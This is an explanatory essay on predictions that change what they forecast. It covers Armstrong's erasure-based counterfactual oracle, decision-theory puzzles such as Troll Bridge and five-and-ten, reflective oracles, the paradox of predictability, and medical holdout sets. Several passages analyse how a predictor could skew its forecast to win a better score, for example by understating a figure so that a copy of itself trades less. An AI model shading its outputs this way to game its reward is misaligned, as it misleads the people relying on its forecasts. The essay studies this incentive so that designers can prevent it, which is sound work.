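The logician's "if" is too weak for choosing between actions, because the agent needs to know what *would* happen if it took the ten. But a program with fixed code and inputs has only one possible output, so "this program takes the ten" may be as impossible as 2 + 2 = 5. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call a counterfactual with an impossible premise a *counterpossible*, and argue that embedded agents need a theory of them. Lewis's closest worlds don't provide one, because there is no possible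 world in which the program gives a different output.

The same problem arises with probabilities. An agent that is certain it will take the five assigns zero probability to taking the ten, so its expected payoff from doing so is 0/0, which is undefined, like the answers that assumed an impossible deletion.

A little uncertainty makes the ratio defined, but the ratio may still not be sensible. Suppose the agent would take the ten only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent loses the money 60% of the time. The agent then correctly calculates that its expected payoff given that it takes the ten is 4, so it takes the smaller bill, the five.

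### Exploring, and a troll under a bridge

The usual fix is exploration, where the agent occasionally acts at random. If it flips a coin between the two bills on one round in a hundred, over 10,000 rounds it will take the ten at random about 50 times and receive 10 each time. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it might treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about the others.

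Even genuinely random trials can teach the wrong lesson. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and would never hire someone who stole as a matter of policy. But a theft that results from a rare random impulse might go unforeseen and unpunished, so an applicant who explores by acting at random learns that stealing pays.

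*Troll Bridge*, a puzzle with results by Sam Eisenstat, is a more severe example. An agent gains 10 by crossing a bridge and nothing by wading through the stream. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10. The agent normally takes the action with the higher expected value, but it sometimes explores. To prevent the 0/0, it also follows a *chicken rule*, which makes it cross at once if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll counts both exploration and the chicken rule as bad reasons.

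Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to a loss of 10. It would then never cross for the reward, so any crossing would be due to exploration or the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Therefore, if "crossing leads to a loss of 10" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. Because the agent is then certain that crossing leads to a loss, it would refuse to cross even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point. One kind of learning agent can cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 on each trip, then stop when it finds the proof.

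A commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent shouldn't cross if crossing would show that its logic was broken. The reply was that we shouldn't assess an action by first assuming that only a mad agent would take it. A chess player who did so might reject a good move because it seemed mad, even though it seemed mad only because she always rejected it.

*Troll Bridge* does not claim that such cases are common, and the proof affects only agents that reason logically about themselves. A simple trial-and-error learner that starts out expecting the bridge to be safe will keep crossing it. The proof is a problem for theories of counterfactuals because the chicken rule, which was supposed to block false proofs of the five-and-ten kind, produces a new one here. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suggests computing counterfactuals separately from conditional probabilities,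 so that the two agree in real situations but can differ in cases like this one. It offers no concrete way to construct these counterfactuals.

### What this means for erasure

Armstrong's predictor instead supposes that a device has erased its answer, which happens one time in a hundred and depends on a random draw outside the predictor's program. Even a predictor that knows its own code perfectly does not know whether the device will erase this answer. Supposing an erasure therefore contradicts nothing it can prove, so the predictor can condition on the erasure without dividing by zero, and the premise does not imply every statement, as an impossible one would.

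As with exploration, this works only if the predictor cannot predict the draw. If the device used an ordinary random-number formula and the predictor could compute the next digit, the predictor would rule out erasure in most quarters. Its probability of erasure would then be zero, and the expectation conditional on erasure would again be undefined.

The troll's trick does not work on erasure either. It fools an exploring agent because the agent uses data from random crossings to predict the results of deliberate ones. Armstrong's predictor both learns from and is asked about random erasures. If a troll bankrupted the company whenever the device deleted a forecast, the predictor would correctly forecast zero profit for those quarters. Users could still make the security guard's mistake by taking that zero as a forecast for a firm that had openly decided to stop publishing.

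The five-and-ten problem can come back through the reward. In the derivation of its best answer, the predictor ranked every possible answer o by the expected reward given o. A predictor that understands its own program may know that it will answer 6. The premise "I answer 8" then has probability zero, so the expected reward given that premise is undefined.

The predictor can compare possible answers without supposing that the program gives any of them. It can estimate the profits in erased quarters once and then calculate how each figure would score against them, as we did earlier for 6 and 8. Armstrong's sequence predictor doesn't need this comparison, since it just outputs its estimate. Scoring every figure against the same profits, however, assumes that the profits would be the same whichever answer the program produced.

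### A copy that nobody erased

Suppose an investment fund has licensed the same program. The fund feeds in the same data, gets the same figure, x, and trades on it. In quarters when the device erases the firm's forecast, the fund's trading adds 0.3x to the company's profit, which is therefore 6 + 0.3x. The correct forecast for those quarters satisfies x = 6 + 0.3x, so it is about 8.57.

A technician could test whether the erasure failed by overwriting the stored answer with another number before the quarter begins. The profit would not change, so there is no leak from the firm's machine to the market. But if the *program* had produced a different figure, the fund's copy would have produced it too. In the earlier example, the two rival predictors influenced each other because investors read both forecasts. Here the two machines need no contact, so securing the firm's building would make no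 difference.

A predictor that wants a good score can think about its copy in two ways. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether a robot should act as if it were steering a second robot with the same code and the same experiences, and note that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". To see why this matters here, suppose that bigger bets also make the profit more volatile, with a variance of 0.8x. The average penalty in erased quarters is then

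(6 − 0.7x)² + 0.8x.

| How the predictor regards the fund's copy | Its answer | Expected profit | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a fixed part of the world | 8.57 | 8.57 | 6.86 |
| As moving with its own answer | 7.76 | 8.33 | 6.53 |

The second predictor understates its forecast because a lower figure makes its copy bet less, which calms the market. Scoring only erased answers was meant to remove this incentive, but the incentive returns even though nobody read the firm's answer.

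Some theorists have recently recommended the second way of thinking. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes idealized agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and so treat their own actions as evidence about similar agents. Its main illustration is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an agent. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that expects its copy to choose as it does will cooperate. The paper also proves that an agent that initially favours simpler worlds will always expect some connection between its own behaviour and its surroundings, because a world containing similar agents takes less information to describe.

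That is attractive in a negotiator, but a forecaster that reasoned this way about its copies would answer 7.76. Their theory, however, is about agents that choose actions for reward. A predictor that only outputs its best estimate makes no such choice. It would settle at 8.57 and report that honestly, although its users wanted 6.

The firm could require every licensed copy to follow the same random draw. Imitators are harder to deal with. An analyst who has studied 200 published forecasts may be able to guess the next one fairly well, and her guess will tend to move with the real answer. A rough imitation presumably has a small effect, but nobody has a settled account of how that effect should shrink as the resemblance weakens.

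### Predicting one's own later answers

Now suppose there are no copies, and the predictor forecasts the year's profit twice, in January and in July. The device makes a separate draw each time. If it erases the January answer, investors will have nothing to read until July, when the predictor, seeing from its records that January's answer is gone, will forecast 6. Ninety-nine times in a hundred investors will read that 6 and the company will earn 7.8, so the right answer in January is

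0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 ≈ 7.78.

The definition of the January answer mentions the July answer but not itself, so it contains no loop, though the calculation might. The January program could simulate the July program to predict the July answer. But the July program may need to estimate what investors have guessed about the missing January forecast, and may try to do so by simulating the January program. Each simulation then waits for the other, and neither finishes. A correct January answer still exists, because the company has some average profit across many years with an erased January forecast.

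Armstrong's claim that there are "no loops in the definition" is only about the question being asked. If the definition had a loop, the question might have no right answer, or several. The claim doesn't rule out a loop in the calculation, which would make the question difficult to answer.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the second difficulty, at least in theory. It describes an "oracle", an imaginary device that programs can consult while they run. A program gives the oracle the code of some program M and a number p. The oracle answers yes if the probability that M outputs 1 is above p, and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. The oracle is called *reflective* because M may consult the same oracle.

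Such an oracle can answer without paradox even when a program does the opposite of what it predicts. Suppose a program asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above one half, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, and the program would never output 1. If 1 − q were below one half, the oracle would have to answer no every time, and the program would always output 1. The only consistent value is q = ½, which is possible because the oracle is allowed to answer at random when the program's probability of outputting 1 is exactly one half.

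Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle gives consistent answers to all such questions at once. The January and July programs could each consult it instead of simulating the other, and both would finish. But in games between programs, each equilibrium has an oracle that leads the players to it, so the theorem does not determine which answer the oracle gives when several are consistent, as with the bank's three self-confirming forecasts. Consulting an oracle also would not change the 8.57 back to 6, because the fund's copy would still be trading.

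They suggested at the end of their paper that the same device could model a predictor embedded in the environment it predicts. Meulemans and colleagues have since built such a model. Their universal predictor starts by assigning some probability to every computable world, with more for simpler ones, and uses reflective oracles to extend this set to worlds containing predictors like itself. The true world, with the predictor in it, therefore has a positive probability from the start. Game theorists call this a *grain of truth*, and it guarantees that the predictions converge to the truth as evidence comes in. So a predictor can coherently have an accurate model of a world that contains it.

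Nobody could run this predictor, however. Demski and Garrabrant object that reflective oracles require unlimited processing power and reasoners that know every consequence of their beliefs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) answers a small part of this objection. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can keep revising its guess at each answer until the guess stops changing, though there may be no way to tell when it has stopped. The paper also concedes that it is hard to justify assuming everyone involved consults the same oracle.

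A practical predictor can learn about itself from its record, which takes much less computation than simulating itself. If its July forecasts have always been about 6 after an erased January forecast, it can expect about 6 again. It can predict the effects of its own running in the same way. If asked how much electricity its building will use today, it would probably get close by looking at last month's bills, whereas simulating its own computation in full would use more power with every layer of simulation. What it learns from its record is approximate, as is its knowledge of the company.

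### Someone set on defying the forecast

However much it knows, an embedded predictor can't publicly give a correct answer to a question when announcing any answer would make that answer false. Suppose the company's chief executive must decide whether to build a factory and is determined to do the opposite of whatever the predictor announces. If it announces that she will build, she won't, and vice versa.

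Rummens and Cuypers (2009) show in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* that this problem does not depend on free will or missing information. Let P be the prediction and A the action, each either 0 or 1. The prediction is correct only if P = A. But once she has heard the prediction, she does the opposite, so A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution. The same contradiction arises if a simple computer program takes her place and the laws of physics determine everything that happens.

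They explain the failure by counting equations. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws fix both P and A. A predictor outside the world can choose a separate value, P*, and set it equal to A. An embedded predictor can't do this, because the past and the laws have already fixed its prediction. The requirement P = A is then a third equation in two unknowns, so there may be no solution. If the predictor announces 0 whenever it is stuck, everyone can foresee that the agent will choose 1. The predictor can foresee this too. As Rummens (2022) writes in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, it can store the correct prediction in its memory but can't reveal it without making it false.

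Erasure suits this situation well. If the chief executive would build the factory without hearing a forecast, the correct erasure-conditional prediction is "build". If the device erases that answer, she builds and the predictor gets a full score. If people read the answer instead, she doesn't build, but this doesn't affect the predictor's score.

The philosopher Michael Scriven, who published the best-known version of the paradox in 1965, thought she could defy the prediction without hearing it. With the same information and enough computing power, she could repeat the predictor's calculation and do the opposite. Deleting the answer would not stop her, because she would have worked it out herself, like the fund with the licensed copy. But unlike the fund, she reverses the answer, so no yes-or-no forecast is correct even in the erased case.

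Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a gap in Scriven's argument. The predictor and the person trying to defy it each have to work out what the other will do, including the other's calculation, so the more computing one does, the more the other needs. Scriven assumed that both could have enough to finish, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to accept this. For every predictor there may be some person who can defy it, even if every person can be predicted by some predictor. If the predictor finishes and the person doesn't, the prediction stands. If the person can keep computing for longer than the predictor can, the predictor never finishes and can only guess.

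Rummens and Cuypers reply that speed doesn't matter once the predictor has to announce its answer at a fixed time and she has time to react. That is right for an announced prediction. For an erased one, it seems to me that Lewis and Richardson are right that speed matters, because she learns the answer only if she can finish the calculation before her deadline. If a firm's predictor runs on a large data centre, she is unlikely to finish in time on her laptop. She would be much more likely to if she obtained a copy of the trained system, which usually takes far less computing to run than to build.

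Using an erased prediction in secret is risky too. Rummens points out that a predictor who acts on secret knowledge has to deal with the person it concerns, who may discover the prediction from those dealings. A firm that quietly ordered cement because an unpublished forecast was "build" might reveal the forecast.

Most predictions work because the predictor's effect on its subject is too small to matter. For example, Rummens and Cuypers note that someone calculating Jupiter's orbit can ignore the calculation's gravitational pull. They call this causal uncoupling and argue that it can never be complete for anything inside the universe. Erasure uncouples the predictor from its readers, but the predictor can still affect the world through its electricity use and its copies, and designers have to keep those effects small in other ways.

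### Predictors with no model of themselves

Building a predictor that doesn't know it exists may not prevent the problems caused by self-prediction. Such a predictor can still model a machine that publishes forecasts without recognising the machine as itself. It can also reach a self-confirming prediction without modelling the inside of any machine.

Suppose the predictor has learned two rules from its data: profits follow published forecasts in the usual way, and forecasts published by a certain well-known system always come true. It predicts the quarter's profit by drafting a story and revising whatever looks implausible. In the first draft, the system publishes 6 and the company earns 7.8. This breaks the second rule, so the predictor raises the published figure, which by the first rule also raises the profit. It stops revising when both figures are 10.5, and outputs that number. If the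 predictor is the well-known system, it has made a self-confirming prediction without considering itself.

This outcome isn't certain, because a revision that fixes one part of the story can spoil another. But a story in which the published forecast comes true will be among the most plausible, and a good search will tend to find it.

Running out of memory can have a similar effect. A predictor might simulate itself, with each copy simulating another, until the innermost copy crashes and publishes nothing. The copy above it predicts 6, the next copy up predicts 7.8, and each further layer's prediction is closer to 10.5. An erasure predictor doesn't need these layers, because it predicts a quarter in which nobody reads its forecast.

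Armstrong's design also makes the second rule false. A system that publishes erasure-conditional predictions forecasts 6 quarter after quarter while the company earns 7.8, so nobody studying its published record would conclude that its forecasts always come true. The predictor could still learn the rule from another forecaster that aims for self-confirming figures and usually succeeds.

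## When a prediction for an unread answer is useful

An erasure predictor can be right every time about what happens if its answer is erased and still publish 6 for a company that goes on to earn 7.8. In June 2026 Heitzig objected that this answers the wrong question. The question assumes "I never learn this answer", and an investor who has just read the answer knows that this is false. She could have known it when she asked, because she meant to read the reply. If the profit depends on what she and others come to believe, the 6 describes a world she isn't in. Armstrong's device gave her a small chance of ending up in that world, but she could not have read the answer there.

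A prediction can still be useful when its premise is false. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, a study of how the search engine Bing places advertisements, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013) point out that every counterfactual depends on a condition known to be false. Engineers ask how the system would have performed last month with a different model, knowing that it ran with the old one, because the answer helps them decide whether to switch. The false premise gives them a baseline to compare with what happened. Heitzig's set-valued answer always includes such a baseline.

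His objection holds against anyone who treats the 6 as a forecast of the coming quarter. Whether she should have asked for the number depends on how she plans to use it.

### The gap between read and unread outcomes

An erasure predictor publishes the baseline, B. With f as the reaction function, the gap between the read and unread outcomes is therefore

G = f(B) − B.

For the company, G = 7.8 − 6 = 1.8. Publication adds this amount to the profit, so a reader who expects 6 is wrong by the same amount. A published baseline is therefore accurate for its readers only if publishing it does not change the outcome.

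Comparing average profits in the read and erased cases can reveal the gap fairly quickly. Suppose a predictor makes 200 forecasts for companies like this one, whose unread profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, and the device erases 20 of them. The estimate of the gap has a standard error of about 0.46, small enough to distinguish a gap of 1.8 from zero.

An investor who knows the gap is 1.8 can add it to the next forecast of 6 and expect 7.8. This works as long as she keeps the sum to herself. If the predictor's owners publish 7.8 instead, the forecast is too low again, because the gap was 1.8 in quarters when people had read a forecast of 6.

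### Warnings, plans and rain

People who receive a warning need to know what will happen if nobody acts on it. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and whose doctors treat her more intensively the higher her score. A score of 30% could then be self-confirming. Suppose each percentage point of announced risk leads to enough treatment to lower the real risk by two-thirds of a point. A score of 30% then lowers her risk by 20 points, to 30%, while a score of 50%, her untreated risk, lowers it to about 17%. The 30% score is accurate, but it leaves her with nearly twice the risk that the 50% score would. Her doctors could work back from 30% to 50% only if they knew that the score already allowed for their treatment and how strongly doctors respond to scores.

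The manager who decides how many beds the hospital needs is planning for what happens after the doctors have responded, so she needs the 17%. If she planned for 50%, she would prepare for about three times as many patients as arrive. Heitzig is right about her, and about an investor who wants to know what her shares will earn. One system can give the doctors the baseline and then forecast for the manager what will happen now that they have it. Her reading the second forecast doesn't change anyone's risk, so it raises no problem of self-reference. If her plan would affect the outcome, she needs a forecast conditional on each plan.

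If the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, as with rain, the gap is zero and both kinds of prediction agree. Armstrong and O'Rourke add a case in which the forecast changes the outcome but not the best answer. They call a question *top answer preserving* if its best answer is the same whether or not people hear it. In their example economy, publishing every company's baseline raises all profits in the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. An investor who only wants to know which company will earn the most can use these forecasts without correction.

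### Risk scores that spoil their own data

The closest counterpart to erasure outside AI safety is a proposal for medical risk scores. A score estimates a patient's chance of a bad outcome from facts such as age and blood pressure. Populations change, so statisticians have to refit scores from time to time, usually to data from recent patients whose doctors were already using the old score. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call this naive updating and show how it misleads. Suppose a score shows that a drug makes emergency admission more likely, and doctors take patients off it. If statisticians then fit a new score to the original prescriptions and the later admissions, the drug will look safer than it is. In the same way, a successful flu vaccination campaign can make flu so rare that vaccination seems unnecessary.

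Repeated updating can make the score swing up and down. The table follows the patient with an untreated risk of 50%, assuming that each new version of the score perfectly predicts what happened under the last one. In the middle column the doctors respond gradually, as above. In the right-hand column they give full treatment to anyone with a score above 20% and no treatment to anyone else.

| Version of the score | Gradual response | Treatment above 20% |
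|---|---|---|
| First, trained before any score existed | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 17% | 10% |
| Third | 39% | 50% |
| Fourth | 24% | 10% |
| Later versions | approach 30% | keep alternating |

Liley and colleagues prove that both patterns can occur when the response varies smoothly and a higher score always leads to more treatment. Exactly one score is then self-confirming. Updating converges to that score if doctors respond gently enough, but the score ends up alternating between two values if they respond too sharply. Liley and colleagues consider neither result desirable.

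One of their remedies is to choose some patients at random and not calculate a score for them. Doctors treat these patients as they would if the score didn't exist, and statisticians fit the next version of the score to their outcomes. This *holdout set* serves the same purpose as erasure does for forecasts, but there is no hidden answer to grade, so statisticians use the set to train the next score rather than test the current one. The baseline is ordinary care, since a doctor may still treat a held-out patient on her own judgement. If she has used the score for years, she may also have learned to imitate it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest that, where it is ethical, each doctor should see only patients with scores or only patients without them.

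They also warn against using patients who were scored but not treated in place of a holdout set. Doctors generally have reasons for not treating a patient, and those reasons may be related to her risk.

Bottou and colleagues had encountered this problem in advertising a decade earlier. Bing's scores estimate how likely a user is to click on each advertisement. They help determine which advertisements appear, and therefore what data later scores are trained on. In three hours of traffic, users clicked the second advertisement on 6.2% of pages where the first had a low score and 7.5% of pages where it had a high one. When the researchers separated the pages by the second advertisement's own score, the relation reversed. With a high-scoring first advertisement, the click rate on the second fell from 5.1% to 4.8% where the second's score was low, and from 18.1% to 15.6% where it was high. The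 most likely explanation for the overall increase is that people looking for something to buy click more on all the advertisements.

There could be further hidden causes, so the reliable method is to assign users at random to the old system or a new one. Such a test typically takes a couple of months. Dividing the advertisers as well is much harder, because several of them compete in each auction. The control group still sees advertisements chosen by the old scores, so the test compares two sets of scores, whereas erasure compares a forecast with no forecast.

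### How many patients to leave out

A larger holdout set makes the next score more accurate but leaves more patients without the current one. As a simple version of this trade-off, suppose that going without a score costs each held-out patient d on average, and that a score trained on n patients costs each of the others a/n through its errors. If there are N patients in all and n is a small share of them, the total cost is about

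dn + aN/n,

which is lowest at n = √(aN/d). A population four times as large then needs a holdout set only twice as large.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worked through a realistic example using a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors use the score to decide who should take it. The researchers assumed about 400,000 pregnancies over five years. The best holdout set had 10,271 women, or 2.6% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method, which assumed less about how accuracy improves with more data, gave 13,313. The expected number of pre-eclampsia cases was almost the same for both, 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size matters little near the optimum. They advise choosing too large a set over too small a one, because expected harm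 can rise faster below the optimum than above it. Lacking the original patients' data, they estimated the learning curve from synthetic data designed to resemble it.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the harm to the held-out women. They put the rate of pre-eclampsia without the score at 2.35% in one calculation and 2.2% in another. About 32 extra women in the holdout set would develop the condition at the first rate, and about 17 at the second. Among the other 390,000 women, the updated score would prevent roughly 600 to 1,200 cases compared with having no score. But a hospital that held nobody out would still have its old score, so the real benefit of updating is smaller and depends on how outdated the old score has become.

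More generally, they compare each strategy's loss with that of a perfect score. Under simplifying assumptions, the excess loss can grow as slowly as N^(2/3) with a holdout set, where N is the population size, but it grows at least in proportion to N if statisticians update naively or never update. For a population eight times as large, the excess loss can be as little as four times as large with a holdout set, compared with at least eight times as large under the other two strategies.

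### Accurate scores that do harm

Withholding a score at random can also reveal harm that checks of its accuracy would miss. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The centre decides to treat only the patients whose scores predict the longest survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

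Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with it and 30% without. The centre used to treat everyone, so a score trained on its records correctly predicts 70% survival for the slow-growing group and 50% for the fast-growing group. Under the new policy, only the slow-growing group gets radiotherapy, which doesn't help them, and survival in the fast-growing group falls to 30%.

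The AUC, a common measure of a score, is the probability that the score ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the policy has widened the difference between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the score had improved. In simulations with a range of plausible treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

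The 50% survival prediction was correct for the case where nobody read the score. The centre mistakenly took a poor outlook as a sign that treatment was futile. A baseline predicts the outcome if nobody acts on the forecast, so doctors need a forecast for each treatment to see which would help. If the centre had withheld the score for a random group of patients, it would have found that 50% of those with fast-growing tumours survived, compared with 30% of those whose doctors saw the score, which means that showing the score lowered survival by 20 percentage points. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial of this kind, which gives some caregivers access to the score at random and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

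They also prove a result about *calibration*. A score is calibrated if, for example, half of the patients to whom it gives a 50% chance of survival do survive. Suppose that, in their simple setting, where the score depends on one yes-or-no feature, it is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it. For each kind of patient, the score then equals the survival rate under both the old treatment and the new one, so the two rates are the same. Either the doctors haven't changed the treatment or the change hasn't affected survival, so G = 0 for every kind of patient. A baseline score that remains calibrated after doctors act on it has therefore not helped them treat anyone better. A hospital that withdraws a score because it has become less well calibrated may be withdrawing one that saves lives.

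### What withholding costs

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues admit that holdout sets look "ethically tenuous". They argue that a holdout set confines the harm from poor predictions to a small group, while the alternatives spread it over everyone. This argument fails where leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable, and they accept that people must then make do with a worse score. Holdout sets are easiest to justify where the outcome is mild and ordinary care is good, as with tooth decay.

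If the device erases a share e of the answers, the average loss per question is e times the benefit of reading an answer. For the company, erasing one forecast in ten costs 0.18 in profit per quarter. When disasters are rare, the average loss can be small even if erasing a single warning would cause a large one. If a system issues 50 correct warnings of dam failures and a device erases one answer in a hundred, it has about a 40% chance of erasing at least one warning.

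Exempting alarming answers from erasure would ruin the predictor's incentive to be accurate. Armstrong's derivation requires the chance of erasure to be independent of the answer. Under squared error, the best possible reward is zero, and an answer that the device never erases always receives zero, so the predictor would do best by giving an alarming answer every time. Designers can safely exempt whole subjects, such as every question about dams, but then no forecast about a dam ever gets a score, and people have to judge the predictor's warnings about dams by its record on other subjects.

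Such concerns may help explain why so much of the research relies on simulations. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note that recording how real populations respond to a series of different models could be very expensive or even unethical. They know of no dataset built this way.

### Questions that erasure cannot score

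Some questions have no observable answer unless somebody acts. A bank that refuses an applicant a loan never finds out whether she would have repaid it. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, and conclude that the question is useful only if people test the treatment when an erasure occurs. Otherwise, the automatic scorer has no result to compare with the answer.

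Which treatments the doctors test also matters. Suppose there are 1,000 untried drugs. Doctors consider 100 of them promising, and 30% of these work, compared with 2% of the other 900. If the doctors test only promising drugs after an erasure, the predictor's answers about the other 900 are never scored. A predictor that gives 30% for every drug would then score as well as one that gives 30% for the promising drugs and 2% for the rest. To prevent this, the doctors must commit in advance to testing whichever drug the erased answer was about. If one answer in a hundred is erased, they would run about ten trials.

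Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest something similar for choosing research projects, but in their design people do read the answer. They would fund both the project the predictor recommends and a random one from the list, and reward the predictor according to how much better its choice turns out than the random one.

It is harder for doctors to commit to testing a drug that might be dangerous. The erased answer may have been that the drug would kill the patients, and the doctors would go ahead because they couldn't see that answer. They can reasonably commit only to testing drugs they would have been willing to test without a predictor. For any other drug, erasure can't show whether the predictor's answers are right.
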